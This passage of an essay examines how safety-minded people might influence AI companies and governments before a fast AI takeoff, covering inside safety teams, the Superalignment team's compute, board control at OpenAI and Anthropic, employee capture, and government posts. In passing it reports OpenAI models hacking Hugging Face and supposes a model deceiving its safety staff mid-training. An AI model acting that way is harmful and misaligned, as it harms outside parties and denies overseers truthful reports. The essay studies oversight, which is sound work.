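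As at a startup, people at the company who want something done can mostly just do it. But the ten have little political capital and can only make it easier for the company to let them carry on than to fire them. Their measures therefore have to use few resources and add almost nothing to anyone else's work, because colleagues will undo whatever slows them down. Within their own team, the ten can make things as complicated as they like. Under these limits, they can collect concrete evidence of danger, put safety measures in place, and try to produce a model that they would trust to take over some of the safety work.

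The ten worried people inside the company would also get help, since far more worried people would be outside it. Outsiders can prepare research now that a small team could use later on a small budget. If the careless company is well ahead of its rivals, Shlegeris thinks the more responsible companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on safety research that the leader could adopt, even if that means doing less to reduce risks from their own AI. If several companies are level, the ten should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at their own company and leave research for the public benefit to people elsewhere. He concludes that having ten such people inside is much better than having none.

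Readers disagreed about how much compute the ten would get. In a company with 1,000 researchers, they would be 1 percent of the staff. Shlegeris imagined them with 3 percent of the compute. The participant who had persuaded him to go higher argued that many of their projects, such as training a model to give better forecasts, would make sense for other reasons too. A participant named Rohin also started from 1 percent but went down to about 0.3 percent. He argued that safety staff need less compute than people building stronger models, and that the company will usually consider their work less useful than its other research. If the company had a million chips, 3, 1 and 0.3 percent would be 30,000, 10,000 and 3,000 chips. Rohin thought the ten could do useful safety work even with 3,000.

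Rohin objected much more strongly to measures that burden nobody, and thought almost none of them would be useful. Even asking another team for information takes somebody's time, and engineers who have only just got a system working don't want anyone to touch it. The one exception Rohin allowed was that the ten could review afterward what the company's own AI systems had been doing, especially if they combined this with analysis the company wanted anyway. A defender of the scenario answered that Rohin was generalizing from Google, whose products are unusually complicated, and that the ten would mostly deal with AI the company used internally. The two sides were closer on who the ten would have to be. Ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't achieve much, and at least some of the group would need a level of political skill that is unusual in the field.

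Another participant described how the company could shut the ten out. It might keep its teams in silos, so that the ten never see the risky work. It might decide that people who worry about AI cause constant trouble and stop hiring them. Or, once AI does most of the research, the company's leaders might run a secret project with a tiny trusted group. Rohin thought that silos form without anyone planning them, because information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organization of more than a thousand people.

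The secret project is the most serious of these problems for anyone who takes a job to have influence during a fast takeoff. It would probably begin at about the time that influence was supposed to matter. An employee would then need a place in the trusted group, which is much harder to get than a job, and people known for raising objections might be the last to get one.

### What the Superalignment team received

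OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The team had several advantages over Shlegeris's ten. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a well-known researcher. It had about 25 members by the end, and OpenAI publicly promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

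Somebody familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20 percent of computing power that OpenAI had promised. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or almost nothing for three years and most of it in the last.

OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute to Superalignment was also smaller than it sounded, because it referred only to the compute the company had secured by July 2023. If, hypothetically, OpenAI's supply doubled every year, that 20 percent would be only 2.5 percent of the total after three years. If the supply tripled every year, it would be 0.7 percent. One of Shlegeris's critics similarly argued that 3 percent of a leading company's compute is probably more than OpenAI had promised to Superalignment in the first place. By this arithmetic, that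 becomes true once the supply has grown about sevenfold.

Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn that it received much less than it was promised, however the promise is read. They said it got an ordinary share in the quarterly budgets and that executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. A later New Yorker investigation put the share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* adds that the chips were often the company's oldest. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

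Most of Kahn's sources thought the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments about compute. If they are right, the team's influence depended on one relationship, which broke down within days. One source disagreed and said the refusals went back to the beginning, which would mean that a cofounder and a public promise weren't enough even while everyone was on good terms.

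Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he did not urge the remaining staff to leave. He told them, "I believe you can 'ship' the cultural change that's needed" (Goldman 2024).

In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes was more open to the change but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. The change has some advantages, since executives can easily deprive a separate team of resources, and a safety researcher who works alongside the people building a model may hear about problems sooner. But once a company has spread its safety staff across other teams, outsiders can hardly tell how many it still has. In a similar dispute in August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which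 assessed catastrophic risks from its models, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Superalignment is an imperfect test of Shlegeris's scenario, because the team wanted a great deal of compute for long-term research, while the ten people in his scenario would choose measures that need few resources. But if the New Yorker's figure is right, his 3 percent looks optimistic, because 25 people backed by a cofounder and a public promise got less compute than he imagined for ten people with neither.

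### When staff changed a leader's mind

In 2026 OpenAI's staff got one of their leaders to back down. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections). It campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). Around the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to pay the second $25 million. He called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

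*How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages to attribute Brockman's retreat to pressure from employees. Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026) says the motive was fear of losing talented people to Anthropic. If so, the staff won because they were hard to replace, whether or not anyone changed Brockman's opinion of regulation. Similarly, in OpenAI's early years, Brockman suggested raising money by playing China, Russia and other powers against each other, and the company dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting.

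The victory over the super PAC was limited. The money was Brockman's own, so no company policy or model changed, and half of it had already gone. Yildirim also describes an intense public backlash, so the staff may not deserve all the credit. The staff's bargaining power would also shrink once AI did most of the work. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the choices that matter in a transition, but the public doesn't know whether the researchers had to persuade anyone.

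In the same week that Brockman backed down, news broke that OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's own models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information but gave no details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

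Korbak said the company had objected verbally to how he communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was her access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had later asked the IT department to remove it. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the three believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputes.

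Outsiders can't settle this without the details. But colleagues of the three may become more cautious whoever is right, because they can't tell what is safe to do without knowing what the three did wrong. Even people whose job includes talking to outside auditors may now see it as risky.

### Whether to join, and which company

Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of Open Philanthropy, makes a more hopeful case from inside Anthropic in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. He thinks a company at the frontier can reduce risk in ways nobody else can. It can make safety measures cheap and practical enough that competitors adopt them. If a reputation for responsibility helps it recruit, rivals come under pressure to be more responsible too. It can also tell the world how the most powerful models behave.

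Karnofsky compares this with campaigns for farm animals. Open Philanthropy had more success when advocates asked companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs than it expected from fighting over the details of laws. He roughly estimates that companies have kept about half of those pledges, maybe more. He says the approach works only for measures that are cheap for the company, and that reaching a very low level of AI risk would still take government policy. He tells listeners that he is not neutral. He is married to Anthropic's president, and Wiblin, his interviewer, notes that this gives him a large financial stake in the company.

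His argument is mainly about what a well-meaning company can do for the world, and less about how an employee can influence the company. It also supports working for a different employer from the one in Shlegeris's scenario. Anthropic's leaders are more likely than a careless company's to listen to a worried employee, but many colleagues there are already making the same points. At a careless company, that employee may be the only one in the meeting raising them, though nobody has to listen. In the discussion of Shlegeris's essay, one participant advised people against leaving companies with very few safety staff but exempted Anthropic, because one more person there adds much less. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already be taking too much of the field's talent, but he joined anyway because he thought this particular job suited him unusually well.

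Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, says that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and doesn't think that Anthropic or anybody else has an adequate plan. He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it is unusually likely to share evidence of danger and support sensible regulation, though he is wary of any plan that relies on the company doing these things at a crippling commercial cost. One reader said that these views fully justified not taking the job, and that Carlsmith could do more as a diplomat or lobbyist for an international treaty. Carlsmith had partly answered this in advance by arguing that slowing AI down gives people time, but somebody has to use that time to learn how to make AI safe.

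Other critics say nobody should work at these companies. They argue that a person who wants to steer one from inside has to win an influential post in an organization already committed to speed, avoid being changed by it, push it against its financial interests, and survive the backlash for long enough to matter. If each step had an independent 50 percent chance of success, the chance of passing all four would be about 6 percent. They add that much of the companies' safety work makes products more useful or serves as an excuse for building stronger ones. One of them thinks joining OpenAI made sense around 2016, when it was small enough for a newcomer to influence its culture, but stopped making sense around the time of ChatGPT.

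These critics worry most that people who work at the companies, hope to work there or have friends there become reluctant to criticize them in public, which weakens the pressure for regulation. One critic expects that almost nothing would change at the companies if all the worried staff left. Karnofsky similarly thinks AI would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his concerns stayed away from the companies, but he believes the world would be worse off overall. He and the critics disagree about whether those people do more good through safety work inside the companies or through what they could say and do outside. The answer surely varies from person to person. A gifted public speaker in a minor technical job would probably do more good outside, while an engineer who dislikes politics and improves the testing of every new model may do more good inside.

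80,000 Hours takes a middle position in its review, which was published in June 2023, substantially revised in August 2024 and still current in September 2026. It considers some safety, security and policy jobs at AI companies among the most valuable anywhere, and recommends avoiding most other jobs there unless the applicant really trusts the company. But it says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason you take a role there", though such influence can be a bonus for somebody who expects to do good in other ways. It also warns that a clumsy advocate can make the case for caution look weak, and says that criticism carries more weight from people who are very good at their jobs.

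The review draws on three surveys of people with relevant expertise. It predates the super PAC dispute and the firings, but neither gives much reason to change its advice. That advice counts against taking just any job at an AI company in the hope of being near the right person at the right moment. Someone whose job is useful anyway loses little if that moment never comes.

### Capture

Capture happens when an organization changes the views of someone who joined to change it. Colleagues can cause it without meaning to. Suppose people rate their worry about AI from 0 to 10, and over a year everybody moves halfway towards the company average. A newcomer at 10 joins 999 colleagues who are all at 3. After a year, the newcomer has dropped to about 6.5, and each colleague has risen by 0.0035. The company's total worry is unchanged, but it is now spread so thinly that it is unlikely to affect any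 decision.

If the newcomer mixes only with a team of nine others, they end the year at 6.85 and the other nine at 3.35, which people might notice. This fits the advice in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* that employees may be able to change their own team's views but will find it substantially harder to change the whole organization's. Real people don't all have equal influence, so a senior or very persuasive newcomer would do better. One defender of joining grants that newcomers *will* be corrupted, but argues that the job would otherwise go to someone who cares less about safety.

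Money affects judgment more directly. An employee with $3 million in company shares loses $300,000 if a safety measure lowers the company's value by a tenth. Few people would knowingly accept a catastrophe to save that amount, but the prospect of losing it makes every objection to the measure a little more convincing. This hardly matters for a junior researcher, who doesn't make the decision. Carlsmith points out that people with influence over a company's safety decisions can directly affect the trade-off between safety and the value of their own shares. The financial pressure is therefore greatest in the positions that make inside influence worth having. High pay also makes it hard to leave, especially when the company releases shares gradually to people who stay.

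Capture can continue after an employee has left. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing staff choose between signing a non-disparagement agreement and losing their equity. Those who signed could still lose their equity later if they criticized the company or acknowledged that the clause existed, Kahn reported. Altman said he had not known about the provision, was embarrassed by it, and had never taken back anyone's shares. But the threat of losing equity can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out, and outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee was content or bound by contract. According to Carlsmith, Anthropic also used secret non-disparagement agreements but has since stopped enforcing them.

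The simplest financial safeguard is to refuse equity or sell it as soon as the company allows. Either choice removes the employee's stake in the share price, although a large salary can still make them reluctant to leave. Carlsmith planned a milder approach, keeping his spending and commitments low enough that he could afford to leave or see his shares lose value. 80,000 Hours recommends staying ready to quit and keeping friends whose incomes don't depend on the company.

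Applicants can also negotiate terms before they join, when they have the most bargaining power and the company has had no chance to change their minds. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval only to write about his work there, and could otherwise publish freely if he made clear that he was speaking for himself. If he could not write as he wished, he would consider that a strong reason to leave. Other applicants could ask for a written promise that they will never have to sign a non-disparagement agreement.

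A sincere change of mind is harder to protect against. Carlsmith reasonably doesn't want to rule out learning something at Anthropic that brings him closer to his colleagues' views, since they may know things he doesn't. But being captured probably feels much like learning. One proposal is to write down, before starting, what would make you reconsider the job and what would make you leave it, and to publish the list. A vague entry such as "if the company stops taking safety seriously" is nearly useless, because a captured employee will always conclude that it still does. "If the company releases a model over the written objection of its head of safety" is much better, because a friend outside the company could notice that it had happened and ask why the person was still there.

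## Board seats, trusts and founder votes

A board seat may give someone much more influence over a company than a job there, depending on what everybody else does after the board votes. An employee who wants the company to stop something has to persuade a superior, while a director can vote to dismiss that superior.

Formal power is the right to appoint, dismiss or veto under a company's charter or the law. Effective power is the ability to make a decision hold, which depends on whether staff, investors and business partners comply. The two are hard to tell apart in quiet times, because most people obey whoever has the right to decide, but the difference shows when obeying requires a large sacrifice. For example, a board that dismisses a popular chief executive needs hundreds of engineers to keep working for the successor. If they refuse, the directors keep all their formal rights, but the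 company loses its engineers.

Some formal powers need much less cooperation than others. To stop a training run, for example, directors only need the few people operating it to follow an order. Directors who would lose a long fight over who runs the company might still be able to stop a single run, provided they heard about it in time.

### The $30 million seat

The fullest documented attempt to use money to gain influence over a deciding actor began in March 2017, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit laboratory just over a year old. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) announced a grant of $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than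 from how OpenAI spent the money. It also hoped to learn about advanced AI research and get to know more of the people doing it.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. If ideas reach deciders through short chains of trusted people, these ties gave Open Philanthropy an unusually direct route.

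Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the funder gave more than money for the seat. If the sum meant little to OpenAI, Hoffman reasoned, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously an endorsement. A respected funder was vouching for OpenAI as a safety project, with a grant that Hoffman counted as larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined.

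Open Philanthropy's $30 million may have meant more to OpenAI than Hoffman supposed. OpenAI said in 2024 that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. On those figures, Open Philanthropy gave roughly a fifth of the total, though its grant had looked small beside the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's backers announced at its founding. Hoffman's point about the endorsement could still hold, since OpenAI could have wanted both the endorsement and the money.

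It isn't clear that the grant bought the seat. A participant in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* said the attitude of Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, was closer to a friendly invitation than a sale, with "no worries if not". According to one of the few public accounts of Karnofsky's work on the board, from the same discussion, he made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. The person who gave this account added that it is hard to tell what difference any director makes.

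That is little evidence for four years on a board. The best-documented decision of those years weakened the board. In March 2019, while Karnofsky was a director, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that could pay investors and staff a limited return, and a few months later Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. OpenAI needed the money for computing power, and refusing it might have left the laboratory irrelevant. But from then on the staff had shares to lose, and the company depended on Microsoft's data centers.

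Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after the Amodeis and several colleagues quit the company to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee who had moved to a research center it funded at Georgetown University, joined the board that September. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur with ties to effective altruism, had been a director since 2018. The board chose its own members, so people with these concerns could keep passing seats to one another only while enough other directors agreed.

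### Five days in November 2023

Three of the board's nine directors left during 2023, and the rest could not agree on replacements. The six who remained were Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora. Sutskever and the three outsiders made up a four-to-two majority, though the same four would have been a minority on the board of nine.

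On Friday 17 November, the four dismissed Altman on a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair. He and three senior researchers resigned that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, heard the news only shortly before the public.

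On Saturday 18 November, investors pressed the directors to take Altman back, and many employees supported him online. The directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI, but no merger followed.

On Sunday 19 November, Altman returned to the office on a visitor's badge to negotiate. Murati wanted him reinstated, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. Around midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

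On Monday 20 November, employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and Altman came back. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had a job for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed. Sutskever signed too, and said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Nadella said in an interview that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, the computing power and the rights to continue the work.

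Late in the evening of Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him.

The directors did win something, since Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first and the new board commissioned an outside inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI reported that WilmerHale had found that the old board acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. WilmerHale attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Altman rejoined the board that month.

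### Worthless, or badly used?

Some people conclude that the seat was never worth anything. Nobody seriously disputed the four directors' right to dismiss Altman, but it made no difference. The dismissal endangered a deal in which staff expected to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Microsoft could offer them the same work under the same boss. Any board that seriously threatened the company's growth would have met the same resistance, however tactfully it acted. On this view, the directors lost their power when OpenAI took on investors in 2019, although they didn't discover this until 2023.

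Others say the directors wasted a strong position. The directors asked 770 people to accept the loss of a popular leader and gave them one vague sentence as a reason. They gave Microsoft no time to get used to the idea and appointed an interim chief executive without making sure she supported them. If the board had published its evidence on the Friday, it might have split the staff, and a threat to leave from half the staff would have been much weaker than one from nine-tenths.

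Sutskever's October 2025 testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI gives this second view considerable support. The outside directors had evidence in a 52-page memo, which Sutskever wrote at their request and which accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the material came from Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back within days of his removal. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. He testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

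The OpenAI directors who removed Altman had counted the votes on the board carefully but had hardly considered whether people outside it would support them. This mistake was avoidable, but some of the obvious remedies would have been hard to use. Showing the memo about Altman to more people before the vote would probably have alerted him, and he had already tried to get Toner off the board that autumn over a paper in which she compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. Publishing the memo afterwards would have exposed the colleagues who supplied the material and might have led to a lawsuit against the directors.

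Better directors would probably have won more than these did, but not everything they wanted. A well-prepared board might have kept its own seats or forced Altman to accept an independent chair. It seems much less likely that any board could have replaced him while both the staff and Microsoft opposed it.

"Worthless" is also too strong because the seat that Open Philanthropy had filled in 2017 may have decided whether OpenAI dismissed its chief executive. Without Toner's vote, the board would have split three to two, or three to three with a friend of Altman's in her place. The dismissal lasted only five days, but in a takeoff measured in months, five days of control could be enough to do something irreversible, such as telling a government how capable the systems have become. The directors in 2023 had no such action to take, since their whole aim was a lasting change of leader.

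### What OpenAI's restructuring kept

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of the new company. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and staff and other investors held the rest. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

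The attorneys general also obtained some safety terms. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can require precautions, up to halting a model's release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.

All the other foundation directors sat on both boards when the change took effect, so on most questions the people who could dismiss the company's directors would have been dismissing themselves. The committee has the power to halt releases, but a company in the middle of a fast takeoff might release nothing for months while its best systems designed their successors internally, and the committee's power would not obviously cover those systems.

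Still, the nonprofit retained some form of control two years after the directors who had tried to use that control lost their seats. It did so because OpenAI was legally a charity, which gave two state officials a say that staff loyalty could not remove. This is a point in favor of legal structure over personal access, although the officials took many months to act.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

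Anthropic's founders had seen OpenAI's structure from the inside and built a different one. For years, outsiders could see only part of it. As late as 22 October 2026, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report, described a trust with enormous influence and undisclosed rules. Four days later, Anthropic filed to go public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements among the filing's 33 exhibits.

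Two special shares divide formal power over Anthropic. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds one that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share pays its holder anything.

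The founders' share lets them keep control while giving away most of their wealth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company. The seven founders together therefore own about a tenth of Anthropic. Once they give away 80 percent of that, as they have pledged, they will own about 2 percent and still have 50.1 percent of the vote.

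But if most of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, its votes follow the split among ordinary stockholders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election at a time, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Staggered terms make it slower for an outsider to take over a board, but they would also slow down stockholders with a good reason to change it.

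The trust's share does not expire, but its powers can be amended. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees get their own class of stock for this kind of question, which gives them no financial interest and lets them vote on only a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned stock as a tie-breaker. Rijo found that employees who go to work for a rival lose this stock.

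In November 2023, two of OpenAI's founders and its staff defeated the board by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic's founders and staff could defeat the trust by voting. That makes Anthropic's structure less likely to break, because the people who would win a fight anyway have a lawful way to win it, but it also makes the trust a weaker check on them. The trust can hold out against the founders only if a good part of the staff sides with it.

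### Who could stop a training run?

Suppose Anthropic is halfway through training a model when its safety staff find strong signs that the model is deceiving them. On paper, several people could stop the run.

| Who | How they could stop it | Who could remove or overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers running it | Refuse to continue | Managers, if they can find replacements |
| Chief executive | Order a halt | A majority of the board |
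| Board | Order a halt, or dismiss the chief executive | The trust, for most directors; the founders, for the rest |
| Trust | Replace directors who won't act | The founders and employees together |
| Founders | Win over the chief executive, who is one of them | Nobody, while enough of them remain |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could order a halt in an hour. The others are slower or have to work through someone else. The trustees can't order a halt because Anthropic explicitly denies them authority over strategy and daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They would have to learn of the problem, agree to remove some directors, find new ones, and wait for those people to understand the evidence and vote. Doing all this in a month would be quick, but could still be too slow in a fast takeoff.

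The trustees may hear about some dangers early. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the company must warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A warning about transfers helps with a sale, or a theft disguised as one, but not with an internal training run, which involves no transfer.

The trust has not always held its majority on the board. In the structure that loops described in early October 2026, the trust could fill four of seven seats, but one of the four had been empty since a director resigned in May, and the trustees had not filled it. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and Amodei, the chief executive, could break most ties. For about five months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted him on a training run without the vote of a director the trust had not chosen.

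Dismissing Amodei would be harder than overruling him. His sister Daniela, the company's president, chairs the board, and he and she hold two of its seats. Most of the other founders would presumably also sympathize with him if he were dismissed, and they could ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. The trustees would need to persuade the staff before acting, which OpenAI's directors failed to do.

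Business partners also have power over Anthropic in practice. Google and Amazon hold mostly non-voting stock, but Anthropic runs on computing power they supply, and Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies equipment, lends Anthropic the money to rent it, and bought about $1 billion of stock when the company went public on 20 November. A long halt that reduced revenue could cost Anthropic some of this money just when it was falling behind its competitors, though a halt of a few weeks probably wouldn't. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the share sale, by its own estimate, so for now its board can risk a dispute with a supplier.

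### Which deciders were still there

The argument for influence assumes that outsiders can identify the deciding actors in advance and that influence over them will last and hold under pressure. These cases bear directly on both assumptions.

The people who fill the overseeing posts change, though the posts themselves are easy to identify, especially now that Anthropic has published its rules. Anthropic named five trustees in September 2023. By October 2026, only one of them, the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still among the four trustees. If each trustee had had a one-in-five chance of leaving every year, we would expect two or three of the original five to remain. At OpenAI, only one of six directors kept a seat through the five-day leadership crisis in November 2023.

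Leaders have lasted longer than board seats. Altman was on OpenAI's board when Karnofsky joined it and is still chief executive. All seven of Anthropic's founders are still there after more than five years, although most of OpenAI's founders, including Sutskever, have left. Someone who could have only one in 2017 should have chosen a relationship with almost any future founder of Anthropic over a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy happened to have both. It lost the seat three years ago, but its former director is still connected to a leading company through those friendships, nine years later.

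The premise that influence will hold under pressure has weaker support. Open Philanthropy's $30 million led to more than six years of board seats for people who shared its concerns, but their influence failed the first time they used it against the chief executive. It had seemed durable because nobody had tested it. To judge whether a vote would hold, anyone who takes a board seat to prepare for a future crisis needs to know in advance which employees would stay after an unpopular decision, and whether the company could keep its computers running without its largest partner.

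A board seat is more useful for decisions that don't depend on winning a test of loyalty. While everyone is on good terms, a director can insist that the safety team report to the board as well as to the chief executive, or that the company tell the government when AI begins to do most of its research. Colleagues have little reason to resign over such a rule.

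## Posts inside government

A rule requiring a company to tell the government when AI starts doing most of its research helps only if someone in government understands the message and can act on it. In a fast takeoff, decisions could move to governments suddenly, because governments have powers that company boards lack and tend to use them when they think national security is at stake.

American law already provides most of these powers. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make companies fill government orders first and demand information about what an industry can do. Export controls let the Commerce Department decide which foreigners may receive a chip or a model. In an emergency, the energy secretary can order power companies to change how they generate and deliver electricity, which matters to anyone running a large data center.

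Some of these powers work within days. On a Friday night in June 2026, the administration imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take models offline entirely. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had gained access to the company's Mythos model. One source familiar with the administration's thinking partly blamed bad relations, saying the two sides "just speak in different languages". This account comes from one side, but it fits what people who favour inside influence would predict.

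Courts can undo such orders, though perhaps not in time. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. Eight weeks is quick for a court, but it would be nearly a third of a six-month takeoff.

A government can also leave decisions about AI to the companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Under an arrangement like this, the companies keep making the decisions until something frightens the president into intervening.

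### The people around a president

Within government, only the president clearly meets the definition of a deciding actor. Most other posts matter because they affect what the president hears and how early.

The chief of staff controls the president's time. National Security Council staff write up the options and settle disputes between departments. Their reach is growing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) put one of them in charge of the committee that coordinates cyber defenses for military and intelligence systems. Intelligence officers would probably be the first to learn that a foreign rival had stolen a model or was close to catching up.

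Procurement gives officials a say in how a supplier builds its product. A June 2026 directive requires the security agencies to ensure that the AI they use is "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Somebody has to turn those words into a test that a company can fail, and a technical institute might be able to do that. A president could also find people there who have run the model themselves and can say whether a company's warning is real.

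It is much harder to predict who will hold the important posts. In October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton used to chair the securities regulator (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*), and his Senate hearing for the intelligence job was only in July. In 2025, few people planning for a fast takeoff would have tried to get to know him. They might well have chosen David Sacks, who was then Trump's AI czar and is now one of the task force's many members.

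Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, lists the vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries among the other members. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and says the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The task force has until about the beginning of February 2027 to report on what the government should be responsible for, and until then even its members may not know which of them would handle an emergency.

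### Appointees, career officials and experts on loan

An American president appoints about 4,000 people, and nearly all of them leave by the time the president does. A career official can stay for decades. An expert on loan from a university or nonprofit usually stays for up to two years, sometimes four, and the home institution may keep paying the salary. These loans are common, as are fellowships, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a technology fellowship programme for the intelligence agencies.

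Under Kokotajlo's more recent forecast, an appointee who leaves in January 2029 has at most a 28 percent chance of being in office when transformative AI arrives. A career official who stays through the next presidential term has a 63 percent chance. An expert who joins in early 2027 for two years covers about the same period as the appointee, usually with less authority.

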